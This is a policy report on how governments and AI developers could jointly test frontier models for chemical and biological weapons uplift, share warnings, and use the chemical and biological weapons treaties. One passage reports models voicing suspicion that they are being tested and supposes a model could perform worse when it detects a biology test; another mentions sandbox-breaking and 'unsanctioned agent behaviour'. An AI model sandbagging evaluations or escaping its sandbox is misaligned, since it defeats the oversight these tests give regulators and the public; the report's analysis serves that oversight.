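In a hypothetical test, a developer gives 200 people with undergraduate science degrees harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the production of a known agent. Thirty of the 100 people who have an unreleased chatbot and the internet succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 who have only the internet. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 26.4. Specialists who try to design something new with the chatbot produce nothing workable.

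| Scheme | Does the result cross a threshold? | Duty if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 if a doubling is "significant" help; not CB-2 | Filters, access controls and protection against theft |
| OpenAI | High if a doubling is "meaningful" help; not Critical | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| EU code | Depends on the tiers that the company has defined | Reduce the risk to a level the company can justify as acceptable, and report to the AI Office |

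The duties are similar, but the result does not trigger any of them automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines its key word with a number, so two careful companies could disagree about whether the same doubling meets the standard. Under the EU code, one company might set its limit at a doubling and another at a fivefold increase, and the AI Office would have to judge whether each had justified its choice.

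If a third group of 100 people used the best model that anyone can already download, and 27 of them succeeded, the new chatbot would add only three percentage points to what is freely available, so a regulator might see little reason to delay it. The chatbot would still be rated High under OpenAI's framework, which compares it with the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline date for CB-1, but for CB-2 it suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

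Comparing each new model with an old baseline is better than comparing it only with the previous model, though the old baseline can seem unfair to a developer whose product adds little. If testers used only the previous model, the success rate could climb from 15% to 60% in steps of three percentage points without any single model appearing to matter.

To reach the same decision from the same test, governments would have to agree on the baseline, the kind of user and the size of increase that counts, and they have not done so. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the parameters of a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release.

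### Joint tests by governments

Some governments already test models together. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders did not include China. A year later they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

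The network's first three joint exercises did not cover chemistry or biology. The first, in late 2024, tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The second, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards held in ten languages. The third, in mid-2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The main lessons were that small differences in how institutes set up a test changed the scores, and that people had to check the work of automated graders. These lessons are useful for biology too, because two countries can't base an agreement on a test score if they run the same test and get different results.

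In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, including their biological abilities. So governments can share this work, at least between two close allies and with the developer's consent.

Chinese institutions test for the same dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. In its first tests, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about their own models that summer.

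For *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, the laboratory has since run the same safeguard test on 14 American and Chinese models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The study shows that researchers can compare models from rival countries without a treaty once those models are on sale. To test models before release, however, researchers need an invitation.

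### Why governments cannot simply share a test

A good biology test is itself an information hazard, because its questions and marking guide would be valuable to anyone trying to overcome the hardest steps in making a weapon. Publishing the test would also spoil it, since developers might train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum can share questions because they are few and have similar interests. A body with nearly 200 member states could not circulate them, especially as the chemical and biological weapons treaties both forbid members to help anyone acquire these weapons.

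Governments also classify some of what they know about weapons. A national institute with access to classified material can write a more realistic test, but it may not be able to show foreign colleagues the questions or explain why it considers a model's answer dangerous. Other governments would then have to take its verdict on trust.

Sharing only the scores avoids part of this problem, but running the test can still expose the questions or the model. If the tester sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them. If the developer sends the model to the tester, its most valuable property could be stolen. They could instead run the test on a sealed machine that releases only a score. That would protect both sides, though outsiders would still have to trust whoever wrote the questions. Harmless stand-in tasks are easier to share, but scientists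 may disagree about how well performance on them predicts success with a real weapon.

Testers also need the right version of the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 under two names, and that the widely available one, Fable 5.2, has filters that block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. A foreign institute with an ordinary account would therefore test the filters and the older model, and learn little about what Mythos can do. Even invited testers may not get the final product. METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one, according to thezvi.

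Another difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result. If a model performed worse whenever it detected a biology test, its score would understate the danger. The report does not suggest that this has happened, but an international body would have to check for it.

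### When a home government cuts off foreign testers

The US government can quickly end foreign access to AI models, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

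*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and argued that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things. The dispute did not involve biology. The government allowed a group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

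The interruption was short but matters a great deal for joint testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the company's statement mentions no exception in the directive for allied governments. Chatham House points out that restrictions of this kind shut out safety institutes abroad. The EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. An international body that relied on the same access could have been locked out in the middle of a test, with no right of appeal.

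Companies can also withhold access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute, and ITPro could not get an explanation from the company. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and Anthropic invited the institute back for Mythos 5.2.

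### Whether outsiders would only endorse the companies' tests

Sceptics argue that an international body would end up endorsing whatever companies told it. Companies write the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Company assessments can also be wrong. In August 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it downgraded a risk assessment it had published in February. The company deserves credit for admitting this, but an international body that had endorsed the February assessment without checking it would have been wrong too.

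Outside testers with proper access do publish unwelcome findings. ITPro reports that AISI described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic left AISI out of testing the next version. There is no evidence that AISI's findings caused the exclusion. Still, any institute that depends on invitations has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, which a body with a legal right of access would not have.

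Several proposals would make access to models depend less on goodwill. A paper from the University of Surrey, written in response to the June suspension, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a common framework for testing advanced models, which the UN's new scientific panel would develop with national regulators. It notes that many states cannot test models at all, so a shared framework would give them evidence they now lack. It also acknowledges that the panel would need the companies' cooperation to access the models.

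Anthropic suggests that, in principle, third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with countries harmonising the standard of evidence. The EU code already goes some way towards this by requiring signatories to use independent evaluators. However, the companies appoint the evaluators themselves, and can do without them if a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

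To do more than endorse a model, an international body would need to test the final version with the safety filters off, use questions the developer had not seen, and publish its conclusions without the developer's permission. It would not need to publish the questions. It also would not need to run a laboratory trial for every release, because question sets and expert red-teaming could identify the few models that warrant one.

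For American models, such a right would have little effect unless the US government also agreed not to suspend it. The government has some reason to agree, because an allied institute may find dangers that American testers miss, and Chatham House argues that shutting allies out weakens the evidence needed in a shared emergency. But the government would have to give up a power it first used only in June 2026.

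## Sharing warnings between developers and governments

The third of the seven conditions is that a finding about a dangerous model reaches someone who can act on it, because otherwise the finding is not useful. Developers and governments could share at least four kinds of information: test results, reports of serious incidents, patterns of attempted misuse, and safeguards that work. Different people hold each kind, and different obstacles make each kind hard to share.

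| What could be shared | Who holds it | Who needs it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Developers and AI safety institutes | Other governments and developers | Trade secrets, classification, information hazards |
| Serious incidents | Developers, police and health authorities | Governments facing the same threat | Fear of lawsuits, mistrust between states |
| Patterns of attempted misuse | Developers that host their own models | Other hosts, police, makers of synthetic DNA | Users' privacy, competition law |
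| Safeguards that work | Developers and outside testers | All developers, especially small ones | Trade secrets, information hazards |

Competition law makes sharing warnings harder because the companies with the most to tell each other are rivals. If they discuss unreleased models or agree to delay a release, a regulator may suspect a cartel. In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, but that exemption does not cover biology.

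Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing warnings, because very few of the people who ask alarming questions mean any harm. Suppose 10 million people use a model and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten, but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, produces about 10,000 false alarms. If the company passed on every flagged name, it would report more than 1,000 innocent people, such as students, doctors and novelists, for each person who wanted to make a weapon. It is better for companies to share descriptions of suspicious approaches, and to have people review an account before giving anyone the user's name.

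Secrecy hinders warnings, as it does shared tests, because a foreign government often cannot see the evidence behind a warning and has to trust the sender.

### What companies tell each other and their governments

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to warn one another about flaws in their models' protections, attempts to attack or tamper with the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, which include helping to develop chemical and biological weapons. The agreement is voluntary and the exchanges are confidential. Outsiders know that members share the Virology Capabilities Test, but not how often one member has warned another about a particular danger. The members include no companies based in China or the EU and none of the university groups that build biological AI models.

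In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Both companies also work with Britain's AISI. The institutes report weaknesses to the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic wrote that the institutes' findings had led it to restructure some of its protections.

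This is the clearest public evidence that sharing warnings can reduce a risk, because the recipient owned the faulty safeguard and could repair it. But each report goes to the company whose model has the flaw, so a competitor with the same flaw may never hear of it. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the company wants it to, as AISI found when Anthropic left it out of testing Mythos 5.1.

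The EU has gone further and made some reporting compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that have signed the code of practice have two days to send a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent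 danger.

These deadlines suit accidents better than biological weapons. Doctors may take days or weeks to recognise an unusual outbreak, and investigators may never learn that the person responsible consulted an AI model, especially if he ran it on his own computer. The deadline starts to run only when the developer has reason to connect its model to the harm. A trial showing that novices can now complete a dangerous task would not count as a serious incident, because nobody has been hurt.

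The AI Office receives some test results in the reports that companies write to justify releasing their most advanced models. It must protect the trade secrets in these reports. The AI Act allows it to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

### Managed access to sensitive data

Managed access means releasing sensitive data or tools only to vetted users, in tiers set by risk. The best working model comes from DNA screening. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations found a weakness in the software that makers of synthetic DNA use to check orders. They told the makers about it privately and worked with them on a fix before publishing their study in *Science* in October 2025. The article describes the problem in general terms, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety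 Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code.

Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS with their name, institution and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive data and software, so someone who needs only the summaries does not receive the rest. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use the material and forbids them to pass it on. The scheme also allows for declassifying data that has become harmless, and for handing the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme.

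The scheme lets other researchers check the results, which they could not do if Wittmann and colleagues had withheld the data, but it doesn't let an attacker simply download the data. The people who could fix the weakness also heard about it first.

Such a scheme would be harder to run for warnings about AI models. IBBIS looks after a fixed set of files and can take time over each application, while a warning about a new model may be useful for only a few weeks. Committees also have to decide who is a legitimate user, and a government may not accept a private organisation's judgement about that government's scientists. Still, IBBIS has shown that there are options between publishing everything and telling nobody.

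### The US-China dialogue and incident line

Warnings are hardest to share between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries and discuss biological risks from AI as a shared concern.

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed that the two countries set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two sides left export controls on chips, the most divisive subject, out of the meeting, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

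Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. The two governments then published almost identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". Neither commitment mentions biology or any other specific danger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

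At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that China had accepted the American focus on safety and on alerts between particular parties over its own preference for broad multilateral rules. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China therefore does not appear to regard the bilateral channel as a substitute for an international body.

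The September agreement evidently left the design of the line unsettled, because a week later Bessent still spoke of proposing it, in an interview covered by Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reports him as saying that China had had an "epiphany" that its open-source AI posed a greater threat than it had realised. This is an American official's description of Chinese thinking, and he had an interest in making the talks look promising. If he is right, the change in China's view matters for biological weapons, because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

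Bessent gave a fuller account in November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times). He also wanted a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint). Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would cover ways to manage misuse. The incident line was not yet operational in mid-November, and the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to the same Reuters report, relayed by VOA (2026).

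Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's published summary promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not issued a summary when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neither Bessent's account nor the reported parts of the Chinese summary mention biological weapons or indicate that the incident line had opened.

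The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Officials prepared it within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. For biological risk, such requirements would be more useful than an incident line alone, because they would deal with the danger before anyone was harmed.

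Mistrust still limits what either side will say. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that the day after the meeting, Bessent called American companies' technical lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who received an American warning about a Chinese model would have reason to wonder whether it was a safety message or an attempt to discredit a competitor.

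### Confidence-building and arms control

War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the US-China arrangements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are voluntary steps meant to give rivals a clearer view of each other, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to end in war. An arms control agreement limits what states may build or do, and usually includes ways to check and enforce those limits. The dialogue and the incident line do not slow either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them or provide for verification.

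Such measures date back at least to 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose work later expanded to include cyber incidents. In October 2016, President Obama used the line to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

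States can also easily abandon these arrangements. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The article in War on the Rocks acknowledges this and warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, but defends them on the ground that real arms control is unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect. Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

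Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that low expectations are partly self-fulfilling, and that a hotline may give governments an excuse to do nothing more. But the Soviet-American hotline was set up nine years before the first major limits on the two countries' nuclear weapons. That doesn't prove the hotline led to the limits, but it suggests that a modest channel need not prevent a stronger agreement.

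A hotline would help with biological risk in one situation that resembles the Cold War cases. If an engineered disease appeared in one country, its government might suspect an attack by the other. The accused government could use the line to deny responsibility and offer samples, data or help with the investigation. The first government could test this offer without having to believe the denial.

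Most useful biological warnings would come earlier and be less dramatic, such as a report that a model gives a certain kind of user more help than its predecessor did. Specialists would have to exchange these warnings regularly and understand each other's tests. The exchange of testing practice is therefore the most promising part of Bessent's plan, although the hotline attracted more attention. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for establishing a habit of talking before the first emergency.

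### Following one warning

The hypothetical trial described earlier can illustrate how widely a warning might be shared. In that trial, 27 of 100 science graduates succeeded at harmless stand-in tasks with the best downloadable model, compared with 15 of 100 who had only the internet. Suppose that an American developer ran the trial on a Chinese company's model and decided that the model would have crossed the developer's own lower threshold for biological weapons.

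It has to consider how sure it is before it tells anyone. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 23.2, so the model may have given a great deal of help or almost none. A second laboratory should repeat the trial, but that could take months while people keep downloading the model, so it makes sense to send an early warning that includes the interval.

The company would probably have no duty to send a warning. The EU's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents involving a company's own models, and the company's agreement with CAISI concerns the models it makes itself. If it does want to share a warning, it can tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum first. They could check the finding and use it in their own tests, but all six are American and none can change the Chinese model.

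The American company can also tell CAISI, which published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI could consult scientists with access to classified information, but they might confirm the danger and then be unable to explain it to anyone abroad. AISI and the EU AI Office could receive a general warning. If the Chinese company offers its model in the EU, the AI Office could demand information from it, which the American company has no right to do.

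The American developer can write to the Chinese one directly, provided that the letter contains no technical details covered by American export rules. The Chinese developer might suspect its rival's motives. It might also accept the figures but reject the conclusion, since Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when developers should publish a model's parameters. A public announcement would also reach people looking for the most dangerous model to download.

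The remaining route is from the US government to the Chinese government, but the warning would probably stop in Washington. American officials would first have to decide whether a test result counts as an "incident" when nobody has been harmed, and then find someone to contact. Before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked how the agreement would define an incident and "who sits at each end". Neither government has publicly answered. Without a working line, Bessent or another senior official would have to pass the message to a counterpart such as He Lifeng during trade talks, and neither official is responsible for testing biological risks.

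Access tiers like those at IBBIS could help the warning reach more recipients. The first message would state the model and version, the kind of user, the size of the increase and the uncertainty. A named laboratory in China could then receive the design of the trial. The most sensitive material, such as the marking guide, would stay with the American testers.

If the model is open-weight, the Chinese government would not have to trust the American result. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which already tests both countries' models for biological risks, could download the model and run its own trial. If the trial confirmed the danger, the Chinese developer could strengthen the safeguards on the version it hosts and hold back a more capable successor, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

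## What the chemical and biological weapons treaties can already do

Anyone who used that downloaded model to make a chemical or biological weapon would be doing something that nearly every government has already promised to outlaw. The United States and China both belong to the two treaties, and a new AI organisation might need years to build a similar membership. Whether the world needs a new body therefore depends partly on how far powers under the existing treaties extend to AI.

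### Why an AI-designed weapon is already illegal

The negotiators of both treaties expected science to advance. Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore bans a virus designed on a computer just as it bans one taken from nature, if its makers have no peaceful justification for it. The CWC covers new chemicals in a similar way through its general-purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes.

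The 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, shows how the criterion works. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the CWC's lists of chemicals, but it was still a chemical weapon because of what they meant to do with it. OPCW members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year so that the rules on declarations and inspections would apply to them too. A poison invented with the help of AI would be in the same legal position as Novichok was in 2018.

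Neither treaty bans AI models. A model is not a toxic chemical, a microbe or a device for delivering one, and nearly everything people do with models is peaceful. A state that trained a model to design nerve agents for its army would break the ban on developing chemical weapons, but the model would count as evidence of the breach rather than as a weapon.

Unintended help is also hard to bring under the treaties. The CWC forbids its members to assist "anyone" in banned activities. The BWC's ban on assistance is narrower and covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations, although its separate ban on transferring weapons applies to any recipient. Neither treaty refers to carelessness, and a company that releases a general-purpose model does not usually intend to help anyone make weapons.

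| Situation | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| A state's scientists use AI to design an unlisted poison and make it for an attack | Yes, because the purpose is hostile |
| A drug company makes a little of the same substance to develop an antidote | No, if the amount fits that purpose |
| A lone attacker makes it | The attacker commits a crime under national law, which the treaties oblige governments to have |
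| A developer releases a model that later helps the attacker, without intending to | Probably not |

The treaties can arguably be read more broadly. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. If a government knows that a model made by one of its companies would greatly help a novice produce a weapon, preventing that could mean regulating the model. This reading is reasonable and would cover help given without intent. But the article lets each government decide what is necessary, so it supports governments that want to regulate AI and puts little pressure on those that do not.

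### What chemical inspectors look for

The CWC lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with a history as weapons and few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Members declare the sites that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and also large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of those could switch to making weapons. In a routine inspection, OPCW staff visit a declared site, compare it with the declaration and may take samples.

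This system is good at monitoring known chemicals and large plants. A new molecule from a design tool is not on any schedule, and a small laboratory that makes it may have nothing to declare. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisation's scientific advisers note that the existing schedules may not capture future threats, and that automated laboratories that can be run remotely may change the traditional signs of a weapons programme.

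The CWC lets any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. This is one of the strongest powers in arms control on paper, but no member has ever used it.

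The likely reasons are political. A request is a public accusation, it may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and inspectors who find nothing will embarrass the accuser. The OPCW's secretariat cannot start any investigation itself, as the organisation's head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025).

A challenge inspection could still help in a case involving AI. If one state suspected another of using a model to develop nerve agents, inspectors could look for the agents, the equipment and the people who had worked on them without needing to understand the model. But a state would have to suspect a violation first, and the treaty has no standard for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

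### The OPCW's work on AI

In January 2025, a temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries began a one-year study for the OPCW on AI. The United States and the European Union helped pay for it, and China hosted one of the group's three full meetings in Shanghai. Such cooperation is unusual among governments that compete over AI, and it suggests that an established technical body can bring them together more easily than a new one could.

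In its March 2026 report, the group found that AI is already speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and the prediction of their properties, including toxicity. It warned that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a harmful chemical. The group did not estimate by how much, so its report does not fill the gap in the evidence on chemical uplift.

Of the 16 recommendations, eight concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for instance to process declarations, spot anomalies in them, identify chemicals and train inspectors. The others deal with monitoring the technology, contacts with outsiders and help for members. Two of these bear most directly on misuse:

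- The OPCW should keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without a check on who they are. It should try to make these companies aware of the risks.
- It should draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, so that national authorities can recognise them.

Both are sensible, and the OPCW could start on them without changing the treaty. But the queries are in the companies' records, and the CWC does not require companies to keep or examine those records. If the tool runs on the user's own computer, the company never receives the queries.

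The experts also suggested that the OPCW use AI to explore the chemicals related to known warfare agents and look for new ways to make them. This would help inspectors prepare for weapons that nobody has made yet, but the results would be a serious information hazard. The OPCW would have to decide how much to show its members, some of which accuse one another of using chemical weapons.

None of the recommendations would let the OPCW test a company's model, delay its release or order its withdrawal. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) says the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and the member states.

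Members have so far mostly chosen to learn more about AI. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes the organisation's first training programme on AI, which it ran with China in Shanghai over four days in June 2025 for 39 people from 28 countries. Participants wanted the OPCW to use AI in its own work and to develop guidelines for members, and the secretariat promised a similar event every year. The OPCW and China met again in Hangzhou in 2026.

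AI was also raised at the November 2025 session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting where OPCW members take their main decisions. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) described AI as having a "dual nature" because it can assist peaceful chemistry and inspections but also creates risks. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) asked the meeting, on behalf of non-governmental organisations, to act before the threat developed further.

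A year later, at the session of 23 to 27 November 2026, Britain warned that AI could change "the nature and prevalence of the threat", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists the session's main business as the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council, a review of the treaty's operation in 2025 and cooperation on peaceful chemistry. No decision on AI from that week appears to be public. The next natural occasion for a larger change is the CWC's review conference in 2028. Britain wants members to update the inspection system for new technology there, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

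### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has much weaker monitoring than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members are supposed to exchange yearly confidence-building reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but many states do not send them, and nobody checks the reports through on-site inspections.

In 1991 governments set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study whether it was scientifically and technically possible to verify compliance with the BWC. The group examined 21 measures, including declarations, monitoring of scientific publications, sampling and on-site inspections. It reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could be useful.

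Simple arithmetic shows why combinations help, and what they cost. Suppose that three measures each have a 30% chance of detecting a secret weapons programme, and that they work independently. The chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 65.7%.

But if each measure also raises a false alarm at 5% of innocent laboratories, the chance that an innocent laboratory sets off at least one alarm is

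1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14.3%.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because a government that can hide a programme from one measure may be able to hide it from the others. Still, the calculation suggests that verification could deter some governments from cheating, provided someone can investigate the alarms and clear the innocent.

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The draft would have created an organisation to receive declarations and visit facilities. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. The talks stopped, and the members did not formally negotiate verification again for the next two decades.

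### The Working Group's last week

The BWC's members agreed to try again in December 2022, when their review conference created a working group to examine seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and the treaty's institutions. CBW Events records that Bonnie Jenkins, an American official, had proposed such a group at a meeting the year before. The group works by consensus, so any one member can block its report.

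The chair of the BWC Working Group circulated the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) in October 2025 and has since revised it several times. If adopted, it would create another working group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", which might or might not be legally binding, and to consider options for a permanent organisation. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in about 2032. The draft would not create inspections, but it would increase the support unit from four staff to seven.

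The draft would also set up a mechanism to review science and technology and advise members. This is the most useful part for AI. Richard Guthrie, who has followed BWC meetings for many years, describes the current plan in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Experts would serve in a personal capacity and declare conflicts of interest. Members could set up temporary groups on particular subjects and would receive an annual report. According to a UN transcript, the draft requires each review conference to decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, so a single hostile government could end it later.

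In February 2024 the IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to act as a trial scientific advisory body for the BWC. They discussed what AI means for biological security and concluded that BWC members need a continuous review of the subject. The meeting shows that such a group can be assembled and can work across many countries, but not that governments would act on its advice.

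The support unit calculated that negotiators had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks, by the end of the August 2026 session. The figure overstates how settled the text is, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report. On the first day of the session, several delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted informally, and the chair told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

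The remaining text also contains some of the hardest questions:

- Members disagree about whether the new bodies should take decisions by consensus, and about how much the annual meeting of members should control them.
- Countries that import biological equipment want a way to challenge export restrictions and sanctions. Exporters want to keep the final say over what they sell.
- Negotiators have not settled whether outside donors such as the EU may pay into a fund for cooperation between members. The United States objected to wording that would allow it.
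- The United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

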